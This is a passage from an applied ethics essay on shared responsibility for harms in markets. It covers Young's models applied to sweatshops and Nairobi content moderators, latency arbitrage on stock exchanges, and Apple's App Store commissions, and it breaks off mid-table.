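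These excuses are not equally good. Wages often come to less than 6 percent of the retail price, so doubling them would add less than $1.20 to a $20 shirt if no firm along the way took a percentage on top. A small factory cannot raise its price that much by itself, because the exporter would go elsewhere. A large retailer can more easily afford the increase, since by Young's account the big brands usually make handsome profits while the subcontractors struggle. The factories are in the kind of race described in the first section. A government could end it by enforcing a minimum standard on all of them, but governments are also competing with one another for the orders.

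### Young's two models of responsibility

Young called the usual way of assigning responsibility the liability model. Under it, one looks for a particular person or company whose action caused the harm, and asks whether they acted voluntarily and knew enough about what they were doing. Someone who acted under compulsion or was excusably ignorant is less responsible. Young still applied this model to much of the clothing trade. She thought that courts should punish factory owners who break labour law, and that bosses who intimidate workers and states that fail to enforce their own rules deserve blame. She partly excused poor governments, but not the United States.

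Young did not think liability was enough, because punishing one factory owner leaves the price pressure in place. For each factory that closes, she wrote, two more are likely to open somewhere else. She added a second model, the social connection model, under which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process has a responsibility to help change it. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2006), a longer version of the paper, lists five features that distinguish this model from liability.

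| | Liability model | Social connection model |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Particular wrongdoers, as distinct from everyone else | Everyone who contributes, even where some are also guilty of crimes |
| What may be wrong | A departure from normal conduct | Normal conduct itself, such as spending more on advertising than on safe factories |
| Direction in time | Mostly backward, towards punishment or compensation | Mostly forward, towards changing a process that still does harm |
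| How responsibility divides | Each culprit answers for their own act | All contributors share it |
| How to discharge it | Pay, or accept the punishment | Act together with others |

A responsibility that falls on millions of people is easy to ignore, so Young offered four ways to judge who should do more. The first is power over the process, which points to the large retailers. The second is privilege, which includes shoppers in rich countries who get cheap clothes and could pay more without hardship. The third is interest in change, which is strongest among the workers, and Young accepted the awkward conclusion that victims share the responsibility. The fourth is collective ability, which unions, churches and universities have because they are already organised. A university that buys thousands of sweatshirts with its name on them can demand factory inspections in a way that a single student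 can't.

Young did not weight these guides, and they can conflict. A garment worker has the strongest interest and the least power, and she may lose her job by speaking up. The guides are better for identifying whom to approach than for working out anyone's share of responsibility.

### Moderators and data labellers

Technology companies buy some of their labour through similar chains. Content moderators review posts that users have reported and remove those that break a platform's rules. Data labellers mark up text, images or video so that AI systems can learn from them. In Nairobi, much of this work went through Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm. Hellerstein (2023) reports in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* that Sama provided most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. One of its moderators, a former university science teacher whom Hellerstein calls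 Wabe, saw his friends' faces in the posts he was reviewing within weeks of starting.

The pay was low for work that involved watching rapes and murders. Some moderators earned as little as $1.50 an hour, according to a December 2024 report in TIME. An Associated Press story in Newsday puts the pay at 60,000 Kenyan shillings ($414) a month, or just over $2 an hour for a 45-hour week.

Sama also labelled text for OpenAI to help build a filter that could recognise descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. TIME reported in January 2023 that OpenAI's contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour, of which the labellers took home $1.32 to $2 (11 to 16 percent). Sama said that the rate also had to cover premises, benefits and supervisors. That may well be true, but it does not explain why the contract fixed OpenAI's rate and left wages to Sama.

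Sama is not a special case. In the Philippines, The Washington Post interviewed 36 people who had labelled data on Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI. All but two said Remotasks had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for finished work. Scale AI answered that such problems were rare. The interviews cannot establish how common they were, because people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter.

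### Who employed the moderators?

In May 2022 Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Meta, the owner of Facebook, over working conditions. Early in 2023 Sama stopped moderating for Meta and dismissed its moderators. About 185 of them brought a second case, which the court later joined to Motaung's. The claims include forced labour, human trafficking, unfair dismissal and psychological harm. Some moderators had believed they were taking call-centre jobs. The second group wants $1.6 billion, more than $8 million each, so the claim must be mainly for harm and not for lost wages. Both companies deny wrongdoing. Meta also argued that it did not directly employ the moderators, and that Kenyan courts could not try a company not registered in Kenya.

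In June 2023 a judge called Facebook the moderators' true employer and ordered the companies to keep paying them until the full hearing, according to Foxglove (2023), a British non-profit that supports the claimants. These orders were provisional, and DW reports that a judge later declined to find Meta in contempt of court. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that Kenyan courts could hear the cases against Meta, but it did not decide who was responsible.

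The next important ruling did not come until April 2026, when the court summoned a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, for cross-examination about her sworn statement, according to Capital Business's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The moderators dispute her claims that Meta had no part in hiring or firing them and that its moderation system did not monitor them. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Meta ended another contract with Sama the same month, and that Sama then announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi.

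*Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November 2026 it was still undecided whether Meta could leave the moderators' welfare to a contractor. Thirty other former moderators have brought a separate claim for Sh3.6 billion, or Sh120 million each, according to *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni).

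Young went beyond liability mainly because nobody can trace a particular worker's injury back through thousands of firms. In Nairobi the chain had two links. The moderators worked on content from one client, Meta, under its rules and, they say, in software it designed and managed. If they are right about how closely Meta supervised them, the ordinary liability model covers Meta. As a partial precedent, Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle a claim by American moderators who worked for its contractors, though it admitted no wrongdoing.

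The four guides are more useful for people further away. Meta has the most power, since a decision about one contract led to 1,108 people losing their jobs. Facebook's users have the privilege of a feed with most murder videos removed, and they create some of the moderators' work when they report videos. The moderators have the strongest interest in change, but many came to Kenya from other African countries. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre cites a Kenyan news report that dismissed migrants would have to leave the country, and so lose their chance of justice. It would be a lot to ask them to lead the reform. Unions could do more of this work, and a 2026 Kenyan judgment made this easier. *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* (Omelo and Nyarianya) reports that the judgment confirmed that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements.

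### A bill about whom workers may sue

Sama had little power over Meta but considerable influence over Kenya's politicians. When the moderators sued, Sama "took its problem to the President", according to *Inside Kenya’s Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026). In November 2024, two months after Meta lost its appeal, the Senate majority leader, Aaron Cheruiyot, introduced a bill that would change who is responsible for outsourced workers. *Kenya*, a study by SOMO, a Dutch group critical of multinationals, quotes a clause that would make the outsourcing firm answer every claim a worker brought under the employment contract. The firm could not argue in its defence that someone else had benefited from the work. Under the bill, workers could still sue a firm like Sama but not a client like Meta.

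President William Ruto described the bill differently at a public meeting in December 2024, telling Sama's representative that "we have changed the law, so nobody will take you to court again". TIME pointed out that the bill had not passed and that it protected the outsourcing firms' clients, not the firms themselves. Cheruiyot said that companies in the sector had insisted on the change: "this is their ask to us as a country". Meta told TIME that it had not advocated for the change.

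Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, calls this "legislative capture". Much of the evidence is better than Stigler had for the railways, because the president and the bill's sponsor both said they were responding to the industry. It meets Carpenter and Moss's requirement that the industry acted to change policy, but it is weaker on who in the industry acted. Meta would gain the most directly, but that does not show that Meta asked for the bill. Outsourcing firms also gain if foreign clients feel safe from Kenyan courts, so they had good reason to ask for it on their own. SOMO suggests that Meta may not have needed to ask, since everyone knew the work could move. Sama was threatening to relocate to Uganda, and Meta's moderation for the region did move to Ghana.

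It is also debatable whether the bill departs from the public interest. Kenya has many unemployed young people, and Cheruiyot says the change would bring them jobs. The National Assembly's majority leader, Kimani Ichung'wah, says it would recognise remote workers as employees, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). The clause also gives workers a defendant who cannot pass the blame on, but that helps only if the defendant can pay. Neither politician's argument explains why a worker should not be able to sue both companies.

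In June 2026 the High Court dismissed a challenge to the bill by 36 petitioners, because Parliament had not yet passed it. The petitioners had complained that senators ignored their submissions (Lawi, 2026, *Court declines to halt controversial business laws bill*). The bill had cleared the Senate and by July was at second reading in the National Assembly, where debate was due to resume on the 28th. Union leaders have asked for changes to three clauses (Kipruto, 2026, *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*). Mutemi expects the existing cases to survive even if the bill passes, because they rest on constitutional rights.

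Young treated liability as the part of responsibility that the law already handles well enough when states enforce it. The bill shows that companies and governments can also change who counts as liable. If it had been in force in 2022, Meta could have defended itself against an ordinary employment claim by saying that it had followed the law, however closely it had supervised the work. It would have been relying on a rule that the industry had requested.

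### Does one purchase change anything?

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that individuals can be held to account for a harm even when very many people take part in it. His book *Complicity* (2000) discusses the bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved more than a thousand Allied aircraft. Kutz thought that no crew was excused by the fact that the city would have burned without that crew. His principle of complicity holds people accountable for a harm that others do if they intentionally take part in it, whether or not their own part made a difference. On this principle, the crews were accountable because they meant to do their share of a joint attack.

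This fits a manager who sets targets for an outsourced office, and perhaps the engineer who writes the moderation software. It fits a shopper less well, because someone who buys a shirt doesn't intend to take part in running a sweatshop. Kutz knew that many harms, including climate change, involve this looser kind of participation, and he extended accountability to them on the weaker ground that people take part in a shared way of life. Young rejected this extension as another version of the liability model.

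Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, have a different problem. If a factory makes shirts in batches, one purchase almost certainly changes nothing, so there seems to be no reason to avoid it. Peter Singer and later Shelly Kagan replied that a small chance of a large effect still counts. If a retailer orders 1,000 more shirts for every 1,000 it sells in a season, for example, one purchase has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering an order for 1,000 shirts.

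| Shirts that other people buy | Shirts reordered without one more purchase | Shirts reordered with it |
|---|---|---|
| 400,350 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| 400,998 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| 400,999 | 400,000 | 401,000 |

If the buyer doesn't know the current total, an extra purchase has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering the production of 1,000 more shirts. The expected effect is 1/1,000 × 1,000, or one shirt, the same as if the factory sewed each shirt to order.

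Mark Budolfson denied that the calculation works for real goods. He imagined a man who prints paper T-shirts so cheaply that he doesn't mind waste. The man prints 20,000 a month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print 25,000 the next month only if sales passed 18,000. Crossing that threshold would add 5,000 shirts, so one purchase would have an expected effect of one shirt only if it had a 1 in 5,000 chance of crossing it. After years of steady sales, the chance is far smaller. Budolfson thought that ordinary supply chains were full of slack. Shops, warehouses and factories keep spare stock, lose some of it and order from rough forecasts, so the effect of a single sale disappears before it reaches a factory.

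The example is sound, but it depends on what the buyer knows. If selling a million fewer shirts would eventually mean making about a million fewer, the effects of the individual sales must add up to about a million. Slack spreads these effects unevenly, so most sales change nothing and a few change production a great deal. A customer can expect to have no effect if they know that sales are nowhere near a threshold, but otherwise they should expect roughly the average effect, and shoppers in a chain store hardly ever know the chain's sales figures. Budolfson has shown that buyers can't assume each purchase adds one shirt to production, but not that the expected effect is zero.

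Price changes also bring the average below one. Suppose a 1 percent fall in price leads other customers to buy 1 percent more and factories to make 2 percent less. If a boycott removes 3 percent of demand, the price falls by 1 percent, other customers buy a third of the unsold shirts, and production falls by 2 percent. Each shirt a boycotter refuses then reduces production by two-thirds of a shirt on average. Norwood and Lusk, two agricultural economists, estimated about the same fraction for American beef.

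A more serious weakness of the threshold reply is that it considers how many shirts are made but not the injustice in how they are made. Buying one fewer shirt means slightly less work for somebody who needs it, while the wage stays the same and the fire exit stays blocked. Young noticed that anti-sweatshop activists rarely call for closing factories. Shoppers' choices matter more to the workers if the retailer knows why customers went elsewhere, and that takes a campaign. The reply is also of little help with OpenAI's labelling contracts, which ended before ChatGPT went on sale. No later subscriber caused that work, though subscriptions may encourage companies to buy more of it.

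Julia Nefsky rejected the assumption behind the debate, that a person can help only by making a difference. In *How you can help, without making a difference* (2017), she argued that a person can help to bring something about even if it would have happened anyway. In Derek Parfit's example, thousands of people each pour a pint into a water cart for thousands of thirsty men in a desert. No man could feel the difference made by a single pint, yet the people pouring are plainly helping. On Nefsky's account, an act can help if it could be part of what causes the result and if, at the time, the result might still fail for lack of such acts. A person therefore helps by joining a boycott that might fail for lack of members, but not by pouring a pint into a cart that is already full.

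A sceptic can answer that when a boycott falls 10,000 members short, one more member would not have saved it. Nefsky's condition doesn't remove this objection, and it won't persuade anyone convinced that an act matters only if it makes a difference. But it explains why joining an organised campaign is more reasonable than quietly avoiding a brand. Nefsky also describes a way in which Young could be right that shoppers contribute to injustice even though nobody can trace an effect to any one of them.

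### Does Young let wrongdoers off?

Young also assumed that a person is liable for a harm only if it would not have happened, or would have been smaller, without what they did. Barry and Macdonald, in *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?*, reject this with the case of ten people who push a rock down a hill, crushing a car. Any five of them could have moved the rock, so no one person's push was necessary, and by Young's test none of the ten would be liable. The law commonly holds all of them liable in such cases, and lets the car's owner recover the whole cost from any one of them.

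Barry and Macdonald's test is whether a person could reasonably have foreseen the harm and could have avoided contributing to it without great sacrifice. Retailers that demand faster delivery at lower prices can easily foresee the effects inside factories. For years they said they had no control over subcontractors. Campaigners replied that retailers should build systems to find out what their suppliers were doing, which Barry and Macdonald connect to due diligence, the legal duty to look for risks before causing harm. Where nobody can tell which firm caused which injury, a court could still divide compensation by market share, so that a retailer that bought 20 percent of a district's output would pay 20 percent of the compensation.

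They also dispute Young's worry that blaming some people lets everyone else relax. They point out that a factory owner's guilt does not make the retailer innocent, and that blaming Nike by name made it easier to get ordinary shoppers involved. That is a fair reading of the anti-sweatshop campaigns, but there was no comparable campaign without blame, so the history cannot show which approach would have worked better. They grant Young that liability becomes hard to apply to individuals, such as shoppers, when their influence passes through many institutions.

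Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), objected that if responsibility always concerns the future, no one can be blamed for having failed to meet it. Suppose that a retailer learned in 2005 what its suppliers were doing, had the power to change it, and did nothing. It had a duty to act in 2005, and by 2026 it has failed in that duty for 21 years. Nussbaum could not see why it should escape blame for the failure.

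In the book, Young argued that one may criticise people who neglect their political responsibility but not blame them, because blame makes people defensive, and people busy proving their innocence are poor allies. This is good advice for talking to shoppers, who often know little and can do little alone, but it does not work for a company that knows what is happening, could change it cheaply and profits from leaving it alone. Barry and Macdonald's test makes that company liable, even if the judgement is called "criticism". Maeve McKeown has since refined Young's theory by separating injustices that nobody could easily prevent from those that powerful agents allow or deliberately keep going.

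Young wrote that her model, like the liability model, refers to the causes of wrongs, so the political duty she separates from moral blame cannot differ from it in kind. A person who contributes to a harm has a reason to help end it, and becomes blameworthy as their knowledge, power and alternatives increase. The shopper's responsibility therefore differs from the retailer's only in degree.

Blame also matters to people whom reform would reach too late. The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan human rights group that Mutemi directs, has made a forward-looking demand for tighter regulation of outsourcing, and it also wants investigations and compensation for the workers. A better-run industry would protect future moderators, but it would not pay to treat those who already have post-traumatic stress disorder. Somebody has to be liable for that treatment, and the moderators in the Nairobi cases say Meta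 should be, as well as Sama.

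## The speed race on stock exchanges: harm that comes from the design of the market

Unlike the moderators in Nairobi, who could name two companies to sue, an investor who pays slightly too much for shares because trading firms race one another has nobody obvious to name. The firms obey the exchange's rules, and no single firm could end the race by dropping out. The extra cost comes from a detail of how exchanges handle orders.

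### How one-at-a-time processing creates a race

An exchange keeps a list of standing offers to buy and sell each share. Many of these offers come from market makers, firms that promise to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, earning the difference, called the spread. They withdraw an offer by sending the exchange a cancellation message. The exchange's computer processes all messages about a share one at a time, in the order they arrive. Among people on a trading floor, order of arrival was a rough way to break ties. Computers measure time so finely that ties are rare, and a lead of a few millionths of a second can decide who trades.

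Suppose a market maker in New York offers to sell 1,000 shares in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for $100.02 each. In Chicago, the price of futures contracts on the index jumps, so the fund's shares are now worth $100.10. Six fast firms, including the market maker, see the jump at almost the same moment. The market maker rushes to cancel its offer while the other five rush to accept it. If a buyer's message arrives before the cancellation, that firm pays $100,020 for shares worth $100,100, and the market maker loses $80. Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage, after the delay (latency) before a message arrives.

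If all six firms are equally fast, the market maker loses five races out of six on average, which costs it about $67 per jump. It has to recover that money from ordinary investors. If it trades 10,000 shares with them between jumps, it must charge them about two-thirds of a cent more per share.

Each firm also has a reason to buy faster equipment, because a firm that upgrades alone wins every race. Once all six have upgraded, each is back to winning one race in six and has paid for the equipment. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) describes a privately built $300 million cable between New York and Chicago that opened in 2010 and cut the round trip by about three milliseconds (thousandths of a second).

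Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, traced this waste to the design of the market. Economists already knew that someone with private information can profit at a market maker's expense. In the speed race, a firm can do so with information everyone has, because the exchange processes messages one at a time. Budish and his colleagues estimated that arbitrage between S&P 500 futures and the fund tracking the same index was worth about $75 million a year. Years of competition had raised the speed needed to catch such opportunities without making them smaller or rarer.

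### What the London data showed

One trade in one index is weak evidence about the whole market, and ordinary exchange records don't reveal races because they leave out failed attempts to trade. When a firm tries to accept an offer that has already gone, the list of offers doesn't change, but the exchange sends the firm an error message. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used those messages in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, where O'Neill worked, used its legal powers to get them from the London Stock Exchange. The data cover 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015, all the shares in the FTSE 350 index of large British companies, and about 2.2 billion messages.

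The researchers counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market. At least one had to be trying to trade, and some had to succeed while others failed. They also had to act at the same time, which is hard to define when clocks are accurate to a microsecond, a millionth of a second. The researchers therefore asked whether the second participant could have been reacting to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and report the result, and the fastest firms needed another 29 to respond. A second message that arrived sooner than that must have been a response to the same news. The time window used to identify a race averaged about 200 microseconds and never exceeded 500.

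An average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, about 1.4 pairs a day would have arrived within 200 microseconds of each other. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 percent of races, the first message to reach the exchange lost because the exchange's equipment processed a later one faster. All the races in an average FTSE 100 share took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for 22 percent of the value traded.

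Six firms won 82 percent of the races and also lost 85 percent of them, since they were mostly racing one another. They accepted 80 percent of the offers that traded in races but had posted only 42 percent of them. Four of the six posted very little. The most common trade in a race, with 34 percent of the value, was one of those four accepting an offer from somebody outside the top six.

The average race was worth only about £2. Total race profits equalled 0.53 basis points of the value of all trading outside races, a basis point being a hundredth of one percent. At that rate, a saver who buys £1,000 of shares pays about 5 pence, and a pension fund that trades £1 billion pays about £53,000. The usual cost of trading, measured as the gap between the price paid and the middle of the spread, was a little over 3 basis points. The researchers concluded that ending the races would cut that cost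 by 17 percent.

These figures depend heavily on how much time counts as "the same time".

| | 50 microseconds | Main estimate | 3 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trading value in races | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| Race profits as a share of all trading | 0.20 basis points | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Fall in trading costs if races ended | 7% | 17% | 42% |
| Race profits in share markets worldwide, 2018 | $2.3 billion | $4.8 billion | $8.4 billion |

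The longest window includes races between firms that are quick but not the very fastest, though it may also count some messages sent in reaction to earlier ones. The worldwide figures are rougher still, because they are based on the assumption that other countries' share markets work like London's. They also leave out futures, currencies and bonds, where prices often move together and races may be more common. The estimated fall in trading costs comes from a model in which market makers pass on all their savings and the new design costs nothing.

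Michael Lewis, whose book *Flash Boys* (2014) made the speed race famous, called the market "rigged", while the head of a lobby group for fast traders called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth". Aquilina and colleagues quoted both and concluded that households needn't worry about latency arbitrage when they save for retirement, but that it costs large investors real money and gives a few firms billions of dollars a year and a strong reason to keep things as they are.

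### Have fast traders made trading cheaper?

Defenders of fast trading answer that it makes markets more efficient and shares easier to buy and sell. Some of the evidence is good. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began to publish its prices automatically, a few companies at a time, which made it easier for computers to trade those companies' shares. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) used this staggered change to isolate the effect of computerised trading and found that it narrowed spreads, especially for large companies.

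But this shows a benefit of replacing people with computers. Aquilina and colleagues accept it, and point out that most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Firms were still measuring their races in milliseconds as late as about 2011. The timing doesn't prove that later increases in speed were useless, but defending them requires evidence from the later period.

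Speed could also help investors more directly, because a market maker that can cancel quickly can offer better prices. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites a model by Menkveld and Zoican in which a faster exchange may narrow or widen spreads, depending on how often news arrives compared with ordinary customers. In London, firms used their speed mostly to trade against other firms' quotes. Orders to buy or sell won about 90 percent of races, and cancellations won the rest. Market makers lost 1.8 basis points on trades in races and made 0.2 on other trades, so their ordinary customers were covering their losses.

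### Batch auctions

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges keep using computers but collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and treat them all as simultaneous. The exchange would then find the price at which the most shares could change hands, and all trades would take place at that price. If buyers wanted more shares at that price than were available, each would get a portion, regardless of whose order arrived first.

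Suppose that the market maker in the earlier example is 100 microseconds slower than the other five firms. Under the present design, it always loses the race. With an auction every tenth of a second, it has time to cancel unless the news comes so late that only the faster firms can beat the deadline, which happens about once in a thousand times. Even then, the five faster firms have to bid against one another for shares worth $100.10. None of them would let a rival buy at $100.02, so they push the price up to about $100.10, which the market maker receives, and their small lead in time is worth almost nothing.

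Batch auctions also have drawbacks. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) emphasises that everyone has to wait for the auction, even people who most want to trade at once, and can't be sure it will fill their order. A delay of a tenth of a second doesn't matter to a pension fund, but a market maker that has just bought shares may want to sell the matching futures immediately. The best interval between auctions is an empirical question. *Optimal Rebate Design* (2025) cites a study by Jusselin and colleagues that used data from Euronext, a European exchange group, to calculate the best interval and found that auctions often did better than continuous trading.

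### Why exchanges keep the queue

Exchanges make little from trading fees. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, estimate that the average American exchange charged each side of a trade $0.0001 per share, or one cent for a hundred shares. Regulation keeps the fee low because any exchange may trade any listed share, and a 2007 rule forbids exchanges from trading at a worse price than another exchange is showing. An exchange that raised its fees would therefore quickly lose customers to a cheaper one.

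An exchange can charge much more for speed than for trading. It sells fast data feeds and space for traders' computers beside its own, and nobody else can sell a place next to Nasdaq's machines. The three main American exchange groups earned an estimated $675 million to $790 million from these sales in 2015, several times what they earned from trading fees. Budish, Lee and Shim project revenue of $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion from them for 2022.

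Their model explains why exchanges might keep a wasteful design even if every investor would prefer a better one. Suppose sniping is worth $100 million a year, and three exchanges each collect $8 million of it by selling speed. If one exchange adopted batch auctions, investors would move there to avoid the cost of sniping, and it could charge for the service, earning perhaps $84 million a year. If a second exchange copied it, competition would bring fees back to zero, and there would be no more speed to sell.

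| One exchange's yearly profit | No other exchange has batch auctions | Another exchange has them |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps the queue | $8 million | 0 |
| It adopts batch auctions | $84 million | 0 |

The new design would attract customers, but other exchanges could easily copy it. At 5 percent interest, $8 million a year for ever is worth $160 million today, so the first exchange would need about two years without a copycat to come out ahead. This resembles the payoff game in the first section, except that here the exchanges gain by holding back and the public loses. They need no secret agreement, because each can foresee what would happen if it moved first. Budish, Lee and Shim suggest that the regulator could promise the first mover one or two years without imitators, which might be enough by their own rough calculation. This would be a much smaller intervention than ordering every exchange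 to change its design.

The theory fits what happened in Chicago. The Chicago Stock Exchange, which was tiny and earned little from speed, proposed a delay for orders that accept existing offers but not for cancellations, which would give market makers time to withdraw outdated offers. Larger exchanges opposed the plan. The group that owns the New York Stock Exchange then bought the Chicago exchange and withdrew the proposal in 2018. This doesn't prove that the group bought Chicago to stop the plan, and some observers thought it mainly wanted the exchange's licence.

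### Delays, auctions and regulators

The most successful challenger in the United States is IEX, which opened as a stock exchange in 2016 and delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds. The delay doesn't change who arrives first, but IEX can see prices elsewhere without waiting, so it can update some resting orders before a sniper reaches them. This solves only part of the problem, and IEX had a little over 2.5 percent of American share trading, according to Markets Media's *IEX Moves Toward Q1 2026 Launch for Options Exchange*.

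IEX then designed a similar exchange for options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a set price. Its system can cancel or reprice market makers' outdated offers during the delay. Global Trading's *SEC approves IEX Options launch despite "Citadel" securities campaign* reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved the exchange in September 2025, over objections from exchanges and large market makers. Citadel Securities, which handles about 30 percent of options volume according to InvestmentNews' *Citadel loses SEC fight as appeals court upholds IEX options trading speedbump* (2026), sued. It argued that the exchange addressed a problem that didn't exist and that the rule favoured, in the words of Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026), "one sophisticated set of market participants".

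A federal appeals court rejected the challenge on 29 May 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* (2026), the judges held that substantial evidence supported the SEC's finding that latency arbitrage harms the options market. Under that standard, a court judges whether the regulator had enough evidence for its finding, so the ruling is weaker evidence of harm than a finding by the court itself would be. In October 2026 the clearing house OCC (2026) announced that it would settle the new exchange's trades.

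Europe has tried something closer to batch auctions. Cboe Europe and other exchanges run frequent auctions alongside continuous trading, and these grew quickly after 2018, when new EU rules limited trading on venues that hide their offers. Much of that growth may have come from traders looking for a substitute for hidden venues, so it is poor evidence that traders want to escape the speed race. The EU's markets regulator reported in April 2026 that ordinary continuous trading had lost market share between 2022 and 2025, partly to these auctions. The model by Budish, Lee and Shim predicts that such auctions would take over if an American exchange offered them, but they have not done so in Europe. One reason may be that European law has no equivalent of the American rule against trading at worse prices.

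The United States may soon drop that rule too. The SEC proposed to rescind it in June 2026, when its chairman called the rule "a grave misstep" (Law360, *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule*). *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026) reports that a senior official expects the change in the first quarter of 2027. Brokers would still have a duty to seek good prices for customers, and software would still search every exchange. But rivals would no longer have to respect the prices of a new exchange with a better design, so the change might weaken one of the few advantages a newcomer has.

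### Who could have changed it

A fast firm that slows down alone does almost nothing to reduce the harm. If one of the five snipers in the example stopped racing, the market maker's chance of losing would fall from five in six to four in five, and only until another firm bought the same equipment. Blaming the firm for racing would therefore be misplaced.

As in the two-firm race, that excuse doesn't cover fighting a rule that slows everyone, and IEX's delay applies to every order sent there. Citadel's complaint about favouritism has some merit, because IEX's system protects market makers' offers in particular. Batch auctions don't have that feature, so a fast firm that objected only to favouritism should be willing to accept them.

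Each exchange can say that it would lose money by going first, and the model supports this. But exchanges are also rule-makers, subject to the regulator's approval, and their excuse for not going first does not justify opposing a small rival that was willing to try.

Ordinary savers have no such power and lose a few pence. Large fund managers lose much more, and together they could pay for an exchange that uses batch auctions. Budish, Lee and Shim value the cost to investors at about $100 billion if the speed race continues for ever, but each investor's share is small, which creates the collective action problem that Olson described. Fund managers are already organised and know how trading works, so they have a stronger duty to act than the people whose savings they manage.

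Regulators can act for all these investors at once. Budish, Cramton and Shim sent their December 2013 draft to the US regulator of futures trading, and in 2014 the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, called herself "personally wary" of rules that set an ideal trading speed, though she was open to exchanges trying batch auctions. Her caution was reasonable when nobody had yet measured the problem across a whole market. But she assumed that exchanges would compete to solve it, and the model shows why they might not. In 2019 the SEC went further and invited proposals for rarely traded shares, mentioning batch auctions and a possible period of exclusivity. The invitation left out heavily traded shares, where most of the races took place, at least in London.

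Regulators could also collect better evidence. The London study relied on error messages that most regulators did not keep when Aquilina and colleagues wrote. The researchers planned to publish their code for others to use. With the same records from American exchanges, the SEC could measure the races itself and test batch auctions on a group of heavily traded shares, comparing them with similar shares that kept the queue.

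## Apple's App Store: a company as the rule-maker

Apple writes the terms on which developers sell software to iPhone owners, and unlike a US stock exchange, it does not need a regulator to approve its rules. Courts and legislatures have recently struck down some of those terms, but in most of the world, iPhone owners can still install apps only from Apple's App Store. A company in this position has to defend its rules when criticised, because it cannot blame the rules for its conduct.

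### What Apple decides

Apple reviews every app before customers can download it, and it can reject an app or remove it later. Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), in which Apple asked the US Supreme Court to hear its dispute with Epic Games, describes the charges. A developer pays $99 to register, then a commission on paid downloads and on digital goods sold inside the app. The standard rate is 30 percent, but small developers pay 15 percent, as do sellers of subscriptions after a customer's first year. Apple takes no commission on physical goods, so a shop that sells shirts through its app pays no commission on them, while a game that sells a character's costume may pay 30 percent.

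Apple protected this income with two more rules. Developers had to take payment for digital goods through Apple's own system, In-App Purchase, and they could not tell customers about other ways to pay. An app could not contain a button or link to a cheaper offer on the developer's website, and developers could not promote the offer by email to addresses they had collected when customers registered in the app. A customer could therefore pay $10 in an app for a subscription without learning that it cost $8 on the web.

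Apple also competes with some of these developers. Apple Music is a rival of Spotify, which has to give Apple a share of any subscription it sells through In-App Purchase. When Apple Music sells a subscription the same way, the whole price stays within Apple.

### Epic's deliberate breach

Epic Games makes Fortnite, a free game that earns money by selling virtual currency. It also runs the Epic Games Store, which sells other companies' games and takes a 12 percent commission. In August 2020 Epic switched on an option that let iPhone players pay Epic directly instead of through Apple, at a 20 percent discount. This broke Epic's contract with Apple, as Epic intended. Apple removed the game the same day. Within hours, Epic sued and released a video, prepared beforehand, that mocked Apple.

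Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers decided the case in September 2021, mostly in Apple's favour. The later rulings in Apple's *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate* (2026) summarise her decision. She found that Epic had not proved that Apple's control over app distribution and payments broke antitrust law, and that Epic owed Apple damages for breach of contract. But she also found that Apple's ban on steering customers to other ways of paying was unfair under California law, because it kept them from making an informed choice. Her one-page order barred Apple from "prohibiting" buttons, links or "other calls to action" that led customers elsewhere to pay. It did not cover whether Apple could charge for those purchases.

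### A permitted alternative that saved nothing

The order took effect in January 2024. Apple then allowed links, but charged 27 percent on whatever a customer bought on the developer's website within seven days of tapping a link. The developer also had to pay about 3 percent for card processing. The table shows how these charges affected a $10 subscription, and what has happened or may happen since.

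| How the customer pays | Apple takes | Processing costs | Seller keeps | Customers the seller can afford to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the app, 30% commission | $3.00 | included | $7.00 | |
| Through a link, 27% fee (2024 to April 2025) | $2.70 | $0.30 | $7.00 | none |
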